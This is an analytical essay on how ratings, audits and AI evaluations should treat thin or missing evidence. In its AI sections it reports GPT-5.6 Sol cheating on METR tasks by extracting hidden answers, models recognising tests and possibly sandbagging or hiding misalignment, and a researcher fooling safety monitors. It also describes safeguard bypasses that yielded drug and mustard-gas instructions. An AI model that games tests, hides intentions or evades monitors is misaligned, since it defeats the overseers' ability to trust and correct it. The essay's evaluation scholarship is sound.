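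Leaving out a small group can also raise the other groups' ratios. Suppose the tool selects 50% of a small group, 40% of a second and 33% of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.66 when compared with the small group, but 0.83 if the auditor leaves that group out and compares the third with the second. The audit would then show no ratio below the 0.8 warning level.

The published summary must give the auditor's reason for excluding a group, along with the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. But someone who reads only the column of ratios would see a clean result and not learn that the tool had treated 1,900 people much worse than the rest.

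### What the minimum should count

The Memorandum counts inspections, and the NRC's rule for its reactor shutdown indicator counts exposure, in hours of operation. The infection ratio counts expected events, which are exposure multiplied by the normal rate of harm. Only the number of expected events directly shows how surprising a clean record is, as the schemes' own minimums illustrate.

| Scheme | Minimum | Expected events at the minimum | Chance of a clean record at the reference rate |
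|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 30 inspections | 2.1 detentions | 11% |
| Certifying organisations | 60 inspections | 1.2 detentions | 30% |
| Hospital infection ratios | 1 predicted infection | 1 infection | 37% |

Certifying organisations need twice as many inspections as flags to receive a score, but a clean record at their minimum is weaker evidence than a flag's because the detentions that count against them are rarer. If the Memorandum required enough inspections to expect three detentions, flags would need 43 and certifying organisations 150. A clean record at either minimum would then be about equally strong evidence.

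A fixed minimum number of inspections becomes less useful as harm becomes rarer. If a fault appears in one inspection in 1,000, a minimum of 30 would be almost worthless, because 97% of operators with that fault rate would pass with no faults found. A rule that requires enough inspections to expect three faults would set the minimum at 3,000. The expected number should count only faults that inspectors would notice, so if they missed half, the minimum would be 6,000.

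A regulator that cannot make 3,000 inspections can count a more common event. In 30 inspections at the 2025 average rates, port inspectors would detain about one ship but find deficiencies on about 18. Deficiencies also separate the best and worst flags well. In 2025, inspectors found them in at least 84% of inspections for every Black List flag and at most 71% for every White List flag. Sierra Leone, on the Grey List, had a detention rate of 5.1% that year, slightly below Panama's 5.4%, but inspectors found deficiencies in 97% of its inspections (57 of 59), compared with 69% of Panama's.

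This comparison makes deficiencies look like a better predictor than they are, because inspectors detain ships for the deficiencies they find. Minor faults may also have little to do with the worst accidents. Deficiencies would still be a useful second measure for a flag like Kuwait, whose lack of detentions is such weak evidence.

Calculating expected events requires knowing the normal rate. The CDC can estimate it from thousands of hospitals, and port authorities from thousands of ships. A new kind of harm may have no record to estimate from, and a rater who assumes too high a rate will accept too little evidence. The rater can instead choose the highest tolerable rate and publish it, as the Memorandum does with its 7%. Readers who want a stricter limit can then recalculate the result.

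### Staying below the minimum

Any minimum leaves some small operators without a score, even if they are good. A careful truck company with two inspections cannot show customers who insist on a rating that it is safe, and it cannot make inspectors stop its trucks more often. Regulators can help by combining several years of data or offering inspections on request. But older data may describe a company that has since changed, and the companies that request inspections will probably be those that expect to do well.

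A bad operator can benefit from having no score. Suppose a trucking company needs at least five inspections to get a score, and it has eight, with several violations. If it splits into two companies with four inspections each, neither gets a score, although the trucks and drivers are the same. Some US trucking companies already re-register under new names to escape bad records, and regulators call them chameleon carriers. A rating scheme can remove the benefit of splitting by combining the records of companies that share owners, managers or vehicles.

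Operators have little reason to stay below the minimum if customers and regulators treat unrated companies as unproven, but this also harms honest small companies. A regulator could limit the harm by publishing the raw record, as the Memorandum does for Kuwait, so that customers can tell 26 inspections without a detention from a single inspection without one.

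## What AI auditors and evaluators conclude when they find nothing

Regulators with thousands of ships or hospitals to learn from can set a minimum number of inspections, but people who examine frontier AI usually have one model, a few weeks and no agreed normal rate of faults. They have to describe the strength of a clean result in words, and in 2025 and 2026 they did so in very different ways.

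### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which would give auditors a common scale. Each level involves more access and effort than the one below it, and an auditor would state the level in the report.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
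| 2, moderate | Several months; partial access to the system's internals; samples of logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; significant safety gaps; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
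| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The requirements for auditors also rise with each level. A small team with the usual conflict-of-interest disclosures could do a level 1 audit. Level 2 needs accredited organisations, with cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. At level 3, several accredited auditors work under a body that can inspect the audit, and someone other than the company pays them. Level 4 would probably need government involvement. In January the proposal classed only level 1 as achievable immediately. It suggested that level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest.

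Brundage and colleagues give an example conclusion for each level. At level 1, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, they repeated the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At level 3, they could see all major training runs and confirmed from records of computing use that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. At level 4, they used hardware checks and cryptographic logs to confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion.

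The level 1 conclusion is negative in form, like the limited assurance that financial auditors give, and the other three are positive. But only the level 1 example, about cyberattacks, concerns what a model can do. The other examples confirm what the company did, so a level 3 report is not a stronger version of the level 1 statement. Auditors with level 2 access could make the statement about cyberattacks with more confidence, because they would attack the system more thoroughly and look for sandbagging, but they would have to make it separately.

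A level also describes an audit's access and effort, not its probability of detecting a fault. In the AuditBench experiments, some additional tools made the auditing agent less successful. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking quality by measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence and by having a second auditor repeat an audit. These checks would expose careless work, but they would miss a blind spot that both auditors share. Testing auditors on planted faults would come closer to measuring the detection probability at each level.

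Companies may also fix problems before the auditors publish. A clean report could therefore come from a lab that had no faults or from one that repaired five the week before. Both labs may now be in good order, but the five faults are evidence of how the second lab works, so a rater would want to see them listed.

The proposal partly covers when an auditor should withhold a conclusion. Under the proposal, auditors should name in their report any risks or information they excluded and explain why, for instance because they lacked resources or the company denied them access. Such an exclusion works like a withheld rating for a single area. Auditors should also state their overall conclusion clearly, with any reservations, but the proposed report contents include no equivalent of the financial auditor's disclaimer of opinion.

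Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing adverse inferences from unjustified refusals and cite the IAASB's standard as a precedent. But that standard is milder than their proposal, because a refusal leads the auditor at most to withdraw or disclaim an opinion, not to conclude that the accounts are wrong. An AI auditor who followed the proposal might give a lab a bad rating where a financial auditor would give no rating.

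### What the developers' association recommends

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, is AI developers' own account of outside testing. It describes practices among the firms being assessed and sorts assessments by purpose, but sets no levels of assurance.

In a confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing how the tests were designed or examining the reasoning from results to conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they use their own methods or try to break the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff.

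A clean result means something different when outsiders rerun a developer's test than when they run their own. Suppose a developer's biology test omits one dangerous technique. Outsiders who rerun it will get the same clean result, which confirms that the developer reported the result honestly but provides no evidence about the technique. Outsiders with their own test might discover the gap. A press release could describe either exercise as "independent experts found no concerns", so a rater needs to know the purpose of the exercise as well as its result.

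The Forum advises assessors to focus on repeating results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That is a good use of limited time, because small errors matter most in those results. The Forum also suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold. But developers usually judge that distance with their own tests, so a weak test could make a model look harmless and reduce the scrutiny it receives. The NRC made a similar mistake at Davis-Besse when it asked fewer questions of an owner it considered a good performer.

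The Frontier Model Forum says reviewers should also watch for errors of reasoning, including "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence." Notably, developers have put this warning in writing. Like the medical saying, it is too strict as a universal rule but useful when tests are weak.

The Forum differs most sharply from Brundage and colleagues on access. They want it to be deep enough to assure outsiders, whereas the Forum would give assessors only the minimum information necessary. Developers do have secrets to protect from theft. But an assessor who has not seen a document cannot judge whether it was necessary, so under the Forum's approach the developer largely decides how much assurance a clean result can provide.

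### Three measurements and no reliable number

In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that none was robust. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimates were not robust because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

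| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Well beyond the range where the tasks give reliable measurements |

The choice between these treatments is a default rule, and it changes the estimate more than twentyfold. Leaving out the cheated tasks left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, so it is not a neutral choice. The upper end of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

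Counting cheating as failure is fair if the aim is to measure honest work. But when people use the score to decide whether a model is dangerous, this rule favours the model by default, because a low score looks safer. A model that can break into the test's hidden files has shown some ability, even if it isn't the one the task was meant to measure.

METR withheld the number but still said it did not believe the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this verdict on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR was open about this, so readers can discount the verdict accordingly. A trend is reasonable evidence about a typical new model but poor evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it.

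METR also took some of the model's visible faults as a good sign. OpenAI had shared incidents from inside the company, and the model's bad habits, such as cheating and concealing misbehaviour, were fairly overt, so METR thought this suggested that OpenAI would notice more worrying tendencies too. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

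A clean result can increase suspicion of hidden misbehaviour without breaking Bayes' rule. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the next model will misbehave openly, a 10% chance that it will behave well, and a 10% chance that it will hide its misbehaviour. Suppose also that tests always catch open misbehaviour and never catch the hidden kind. A clean test then rules out open misbehaviour, and the chances of good behaviour and hidden misbehaviour each rise from 10% to 50%.

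It is less clear that an auditor who notices open faults can also notice hidden ones. The test in which Anthropic's auditor caught every saboteur, for example, included only overt ones. In an exercise described in METR's June progress report (2026), a METR researcher acting in place of an AI model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Monitoring may therefore work much better while models still write down what they intend. METR praised OpenAI for not training against that written reasoning. Such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

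OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also concedes that OpenAI had a legal right to block risk conclusions based on confidential information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If an evaluation under such terms never appeared, outsiders could not tell whether the evaluator had nothing to report or the company had blocked publication.

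### Apollo declines and AISI reports a null result

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published Apollo's explanation in the model's system card, the developer's report on how it tested the model. Apollo received an early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. It added that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

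Apollo's statement is very close to a financial auditor's disclaimer. The reason Apollo gave shows that it needed more time. In the last sentence, Apollo also rules out quoting the absence of egregious misalignment as an endorsement. Anthropic called the engagement inconclusive and released the model without an assessment from Apollo, so the disclaimer did not delay the release.

AISI tested an early version of the same model over three working days and found no attempts to sabotage AI safety research on its own set of tasks. It cautioned that the model might still commit sabotage extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. AISI also noted that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the test, and that the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

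Both statements are defensible. AISI reported only what happened on its tasks, which it could do truthfully however weak the evidence was about other situations. A general assessment of the model's alignment would have required more evidence. But a hurried reader of AISI's statement, unlike a reader of Apollo's, may remember only "no instances of research sabotage," because AISI lists limitations without indicating how large each one is.

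AISI also measured how well the model recognised tests, and compared it with two earlier Claude models.

| AISI's measurement | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned that it was in an evaluation | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified which of two conversations was an evaluation | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single interaction as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
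| Refused safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Opus 4.6 remarked less often than its predecessors that it was being tested, but it was better at recognising tests when asked. Evaluators who counted only its remarks would have thought that models were becoming less aware of being tested. Apollo used different tests and saw such remarks often, which is another reason not to treat their frequency as a stable measure of what the model recognises.

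The refusals in the bottom row reduce coverage, because a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. If these refusal rates applied throughout AISI's sabotage tests, Opus 4.6 attempted about 74% of its tasks and the earlier models only about 40%. A clean result for an earlier model would then cover little more than half as much work as one for Opus 4.6. Anyone who reports that a model committed no sabotage should also report how many tasks it attempted.

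In one of its own tests, which relied less on invented scenarios, Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on 9,000 randomly chosen requests that people inside the company had made to its coding tool, and flagged no sabotage. By the rule of three, the rate of sabotage on such requests is probably below 1 in 3,000 if Anthropic's checks catch every case, or below 1 in 1,500 if they catch half. The bound applies to everyday coding work, so a model that sabotages work only when a rare opportunity arises would also pass this test.

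### An outside review of a risk report

Anthropic also published a long argument that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, which METR assessed publicly in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers read the unredacted version and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. They graded the rigour of the analysis behind each claim separately from whether they agreed with the claim.

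| Anthropic's claim | Rigour of the analysis | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |

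METR agreed that Anthropic had found nothing but was unsure whether Anthropic would have found any goals the model was hiding. Few published reviews distinguish so plainly between finding no problem and being likely to find one if it existed, and AI auditors could easily copy the format.

METR was doubtful partly because the model might have recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. The same reasoning applies when two testers search independently and one finds problems that the other missed. METR also pointed out that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would have counted as a sign of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, it is hard to say what result would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

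A smaller example shows how to check a gap in coverage instead of assuming it is clean. Anthropic had automatically scanned its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic staff did a basic check that these environments looked no more worrying than the rest, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

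METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on how realistic anyone's test was. But the dangers that Anthropic's argument covers include a model corrupting its successors' training data, and a few weeks without a major incident provide little reassurance about damage that might take a year to appear.

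### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

The evaluators in these cases decided for themselves how to respond to weak evidence, but AI developers often follow a default set in advance in their safety frameworks, which are company rules on what precautions a model needs. The developer can release a model with ordinary safeguards if tests show that it is clearly below a danger threshold. If the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, it applies the stricter safeguards required for models that have.

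Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter protections. It had not established that the model could seriously help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI writes that it is "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. With this wording, OpenAI commits to the safeguards without claiming that tests have proved the capability. A reader should therefore not record such a classification as a finding that the model is dangerous.

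OpenAI makes a firmer claim about AI self-improvement, stating that none of the three models reaches the High threshold. METR's evaluation does not settle whether that is true, because METR gave its view only on the more demanding Critical threshold and had no robust measurement of its own to support even that view.

The precautionary default is sensible when missing a danger would do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. But safeguards can block legitimate users, such as security staff testing their own networks. The default may also weaken the incentive to test, because a company that will apply the safeguards anyway saves money by not finding out exactly what the model can do. The company would then know less about how close the model was to the next threshold.

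### Why safeguards need the opposite assumption

If a developer treats a model as dangerous, the model is only as safe as its safeguards, so the developer must test those too. A clean capability test means that the testers could not get the model to do something dangerous, while a clean safeguard test means that they could not get past the safeguards. When the evidence is too weak to decide, caution requires assuming that the model has the dangerous capability and that its safeguards can be bypassed.

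| What testers examined | If a clean result is convincing | If it is unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability | Ordinary safeguards are enough for that danger | Assume that the ability is present and add safeguards |
| A safeguard | The developer can rely on it | Assume that the safeguard fails, then strengthen it or restrict access |

If evaluators cannot rule out that a model can help build a weapon, they have good reason to assume that it can, but failing to rule out that a filter works is a bad reason to assume that it does. A rating scheme that always assumed "present" or always assumed "absent" when evidence was missing would get one of these cases wrong. A single default would have to be based on risk, for example by assuming the more dangerous answer each time.

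A developer that is unsure about a model's abilities can fall back on safeguards. If it is unsure about the safeguards, it has fewer and more expensive options: improving them, limiting who can use the model or delaying the release.

The system card for Opus 4.6 shows how easily a safeguard test can falsely reassure evaluators. Anthropic found that the model reliably refused direct requests for instructions to make controlled drugs, but occasionally complied when the request used molecular formulas or was written as an advanced exam question. In a small pilot where the model operated desktop software, an automated tester got it to write detailed instructions for making mustard gas in a spreadsheet.

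Anthropic found similar weaknesses when it tested the previous model, Opus 4.5, in the desktop pilot, so the gap was not new. Tests limited to text conversations could have missed it. A safeguard rating should therefore name the formats and kinds of attack that testers tried. The Frontier Model Forum adds that even expert teams may miss new methods, and that the most dangerous attacks might emerge only after release.

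### What an argument from inability requires

Developers can avoid relying on safeguards if they can show that a model could not cause a given harm even if it or its user tried. This is called an inability argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* makes one under the heading "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment" and discusses the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

To make such an argument, a developer needs to show that its testers tried hard to bring out the ability, because a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools, prompts and number of attempts it was given. A refusal doesn't show inability either, because an attacker may find a way around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend testing versions without safety guardrails to find the upper limit of the risk. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with access to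 the model's raw written reasoning.

Strong elicitation may also include training the model on the task. In AISI's game, this training brought out the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence on whether Opus 4.6 could disguise its reasoning, in part because Anthropic had not used further training to elicit that ability.

Anthropic and METR also disagreed about SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic let the model think in a hidden scratchpad and described its score as roughly the highest that maximal elicitation could achieve, but METR expected that more training could raise it. Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's performance. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the model's ability but made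 METR more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Because nobody can try everything, the argument also needs a margin. Suppose a lab considers a model dangerous if it completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 35%. The lab can argue that the model would stay below the threshold if better tools and training have raised the scores of similar models by at most 15 percentage points, but not if they have raised them by 30. A report that gave only the 35% score would leave out the size of those gains, which the argument depends on.

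METR found the claim that Opus 4.6 has limited ability to work alone poorly supported. Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch a worrying new ability. METR also wanted more testable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. For example, if a lab predicted that its model would fail ten long tasks and the model completed three, the lab's argument would clearly need revising.

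As models improve, developers will less often be able to use inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Gomez and colleagues observe that these arguments justified much of the past emphasis on testing models, but that their limits show once models cross higher capability thresholds. A developer then has to argue from its safeguards and its own conduct, and a clean capability test doesn't support those arguments.

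### What the law asks of auditors

The new audit laws give auditors more to do, but it is less clear what an auditor should write when there is too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Illinois has the most specific requirements. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, formerly Senate Bill 315, requires annual audits of each large frontier developer's compliance and internal controls. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and, if not, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

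That describes an auditor who can tell whether the developer complied, but if the developer's logs are unreliable, the auditor may not be able to. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that another part of the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," which may offer a solution. In financial auditing, such standards include rules on qualified opinions and disclaimers, so an auditor could reasonably argue that the same options apply. But Brundage and colleagues found that no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI existed at the start of 2026. Illinois would help its first auditors by confirming that "unable to determine" is an acceptable answer and requiring them to give the reason.

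The Act should at least make scope limitations less common. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that developers must give auditors the unredacted materials they reasonably need, under reasonable security arrangements. The auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The public will see less than the auditor, because the developer only has to publish a high-level summary, within 30 days. If the summary omits what the auditor could not examine, readers cannot judge a finding of substantial compliance. Even a well-supported finding would not show that the developer's safety work is adequate, because developers write their own frameworks, as they do in California.

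Neither California nor New York required independent audits in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that pays for a voluntary audit in California to limit its liability has little use for a disclaimer, so auditors may be pressured to reach a conclusion from thin evidence.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, companies must decide who will assess their management of serious risks, document that decision and have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body, Gomez and colleagues explain. The assessors can be employees or outsiders, and this commitment places no direct obligations on outside assessors. An assessor who lacks evidence must therefore look to professional standards or the contract with the company for guidance.

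The same is probably true of the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, whose six signatories have agreed to hire external auditors. The signatories could settle this in their contracts by requiring each auditor to state what it could not examine, allowing it to decline to reach a conclusion, and giving it the right to publish that decision.

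## Scoring an area with little activity or little inspection

Auditors who lack evidence can decline to reach a conclusion. Publishers of scorecards find this harder, because they compare companies side by side and readers expect an entry in every box. Three public scorecards of AI companies treat missing information differently, and the treatment affects where some companies rank.

### What public scorecards do with silence

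*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 things it discloses, such as the size of its training data or its policy on whistleblowers. xAI submitted no account of its practices, so the researchers searched its public documents and gave it 14 points, with none of the five for risks. Giving no points for silence is reasonable when measuring transparency. But the zero for risks shows only that xAI had published too little, and isn't evidence that it did no risk testing.

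The index scores some silent companies but not others. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. The researchers also scored six others, including xAI, because of their importance to the industry. The remaining ten, including Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score. A company that declines to take part may get a low score or none, depending on how important the researchers think it is to the industry.

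Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rate the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria for SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. A framework scores 0% on any criterion it doesn't mention. Cohere has the lowest overall score, at 8%. Six other companies, including Mistral, had promised to publish frameworks but did not, and they have no score. Cohere therefore ranks last because its framework is thin, even though Mistral published none. Counting the six as zeros would lower the median from 18% to about 14%. Stelling and colleagues name all six in a footnote, but someone who looks only at the ranking would miss them.

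Whether a company counts as silent depends partly on which sources the rater checks. Stelling and colleagues chose to ignore evidence outside the frameworks, such as model cards and research papers, and they concede that they may underrate companies with strong internal practices but sparse documents. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

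In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts grades nine companies in six areas, using public documents and a survey that only five of the companies returned. The experts have no fixed weights and no fixed rule for missing evidence. In governance, their grades for the weaker companies "turned largely on absence of evidence." DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F. Some experts saw little to evaluate at these companies, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

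Alibaba Cloud got a D- for governance, although the institute cites a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower there. It may have earned the higher grade on other evidence. But the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot check whether the panel penalised silence more heavily than a known fault.

The Future of Life Institute also leaves out some subjects. For example, it does not assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. As a result, no company's grade falls when all of them withhold the same important information.

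Mistral shows how much these choices matter.

| Scorecard | What happens when information is missing | Mistral's result |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | No point for the item | No points on any of 34 items about data, computing power and other resources |
| Stelling and colleagues | 0% for the criterion, but no score for a company without a framework | Not rated |
| Future of Life Institute | The experts decide | F, last of nine companies |

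### One lab, four averages

Suppose a scheme rates labs in six equally weighted areas, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). One lab scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 in four of them. The auditors ran out of time before they reached the fifth area, and there was no activity in the sixth.

| Treatment of the two blanks | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 11 / 4 | 2.75 |
| Count them as best (4) | 19 / 6 | 3.17 |
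| Count them as middling (2.5) | 16 / 6 | 2.67 |
| Count them as worst (1) | 13 / 6 | 2.17 |

This lab's average is almost the same whether the scheme leaves the blanks out or counts them as middling, but only because the lab's scores are close to the middle of the scale. A lab with a 4 in each of the four rated areas would average 4.0 under the first method and 3.5 under the second.

The scheme could instead publish "between 2.17 and 3.17, with four of six areas rated." The average would be 2.17 if both missing scores were 1, and 3.17 if both were 4. The width of the range is the share of areas missing multiplied by the difference between the best and worst possible scores. Here that is 2/6 × 3, or one point.

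The range helps readers compare labs. Suppose a second lab also scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 in the first four areas, and scores 2 in each of the other two, for an average of 2.5. If the scheme leaves out blanks, the first lab ranks higher with 2.75, even though the two labs scored the same in every area where auditors rated both. The first lab's range includes 2.5, which shows readers that there isn't enough evidence to tell which lab is better.

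Customers can also act on a range. A customer who requires an average of at least 2 can accept the first lab whatever the missing scores are, and one who requires 3.5 can reject it. A customer who requires 2.5 needs more information, which auditors could provide by inspecting the areas without scores. If they inspected the fifth area and gave it a 3, the range would narrow to between 2.5 and 3.0.

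A range has two weaknesses. It assumes that the four published scores are correct, even if some are based on little inspection. It also treats the areas as interchangeable. If the uninspected area is the security of the model weights, a cautious customer might reject the lab even though its lowest possible average is acceptable.

### Borrowing evidence from other labs

A rater can also fill a gap in a lab's record using the records of similar labs. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls an estimate based on little evidence towards the peer group's average. The simple model for truck companies with few inspections worked this way.

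Suppose a lab's peers fail 10% of a certain kind of safety test, and the rater gives this average the weight of 20 tests. Each lab then starts as if it had failed 2 tests out of 20, and the rater adds its own results:

estimated failure rate = (2 + failures) / (20 + tests)

The last column below gives the failure rate that the lab has a 5% chance of exceeding, assuming peers' rates follow a beta distribution, the standard choice for this calculation.

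| The lab's own record | Estimated failure rate | Weight on its own record | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 10% | 0% | 23% |
| No failures in 5 tests | 8% | 20% | 18% |
| No failures in 100 tests | 1.7% | 83% | 3.9% |

Most of the reassurance about the lab with five clean tests comes from data on its peers. By themselves, the five tests rule out only failure rates above about 45% (with 95% confidence).

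In this example, giving the peers' average the weight of 20 tests implies that their true failure rates have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The rater should give the average more weight if the peers all fail at nearly the same rate, and less if their rates vary widely.

A rater needs many peers to estimate both the average and the variation, but the Future of Life Institute rates only nine companies. Suppose eight of nine labs fail 5% of their tests and the ninth fails 50%. Their average is 10%, and a careful lab that passes five tests would get an estimated failure rate of 8%. That is worse than the true rate of eight of its nine peers, because the one bad lab raised the average.

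Shrinkage is also unfair when the peers differ too much from one another. In the transparency index, the top three companies averaged 78 points, the middle seven averaged 36, and the bottom three averaged 15. The overall average of 41 would be a poor guess for a company that belonged in the top or bottom group. The peers with available data may be better than the rest. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so their average would be too high for a company that submitted nothing.

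A lab could exploit shrinkage by refusing to be tested. With no tests, its estimated failure rate would be the peer average of 10%, but if it allowed five tests and failed one, the estimate would be 12%. A rater should never use shrinkage to fill a gap that the lab created. Shrinkage works best as a forecast for a small developer with dozens of comparable peers. As a grade for one of a handful of frontier labs, it depends too much on what other companies did. A rater who uses it that way anyway should print the lab's own test results beside the grade.

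### How a default rule changes behaviour

A lab that knows the default rule can plan around it. Suppose the scheme leaves blanks out of the average, and auditors now want to inspect the fifth area of the lab that averages 2.75. The sixth area still has little activity, so the new average would cover five scores.

| Score the lab expects in the fifth area | Average if it lets the auditors in | Average if it keeps them out |
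|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.75 |

The lab gains by hiding any area it expects to score below its current average. If every lab did this, the published averages would rise without anyone's safety work improving. Customers would also learn least about the areas where labs were weakest.

Counting a blank as a failure removes the benefit of hiding but can punish a lab for its auditors' choices. If the lab would have earned a 3 in the fifth area but the auditors ran out of time, its average would be 2.4 instead of 2.8, even though it had refused nothing. The lab might then pay its auditors for extra days to avoid a blank, which gives auditors a reason to work slowly. In an area with little activity, staff would have a reason to create some. An incident team, for example, might log every false alarm as an incident.

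### When readers should treat silence as bad news

A scheme may not need to penalise blanks, because readers will do it themselves. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in separate papers in 1981, and economists now call the process unravelling.

Suppose four labs deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each lab knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and customers know this. If all four kept quiet, customers would assume each deserved the average, 2.5. The labs with a 3 and a 4 would do better by publishing. Customers would then expect an average of 1.5 from the two silent labs, so the lab with a 2 would publish as well. The lab with a 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing, and customers would correctly infer its score from its silence.

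The argument fails if publishing does a lab too much harm. Suppose the harm equals losing 0.6 of a point. The labs with a 4 and a 3 would still publish, but the lab with a 2 would stay silent, because it would gain only half a point by separating itself from the lab with a 1. AI companies do face such harm. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing details of risks could expose companies to lawsuits, and that copyright cases discourage them from describing their training data.

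It also fails if customers can't tell a lab that is hiding a score from one that has no score to publish. Suppose auditors have inspected the four labs but not four others, which also deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the inspected labs with a 1 and a 2 stay silent, they join the four uninspected labs, which did nothing wrong, in a silent group with an average score of about 2.2. Both labs are better off in that group than if they published.

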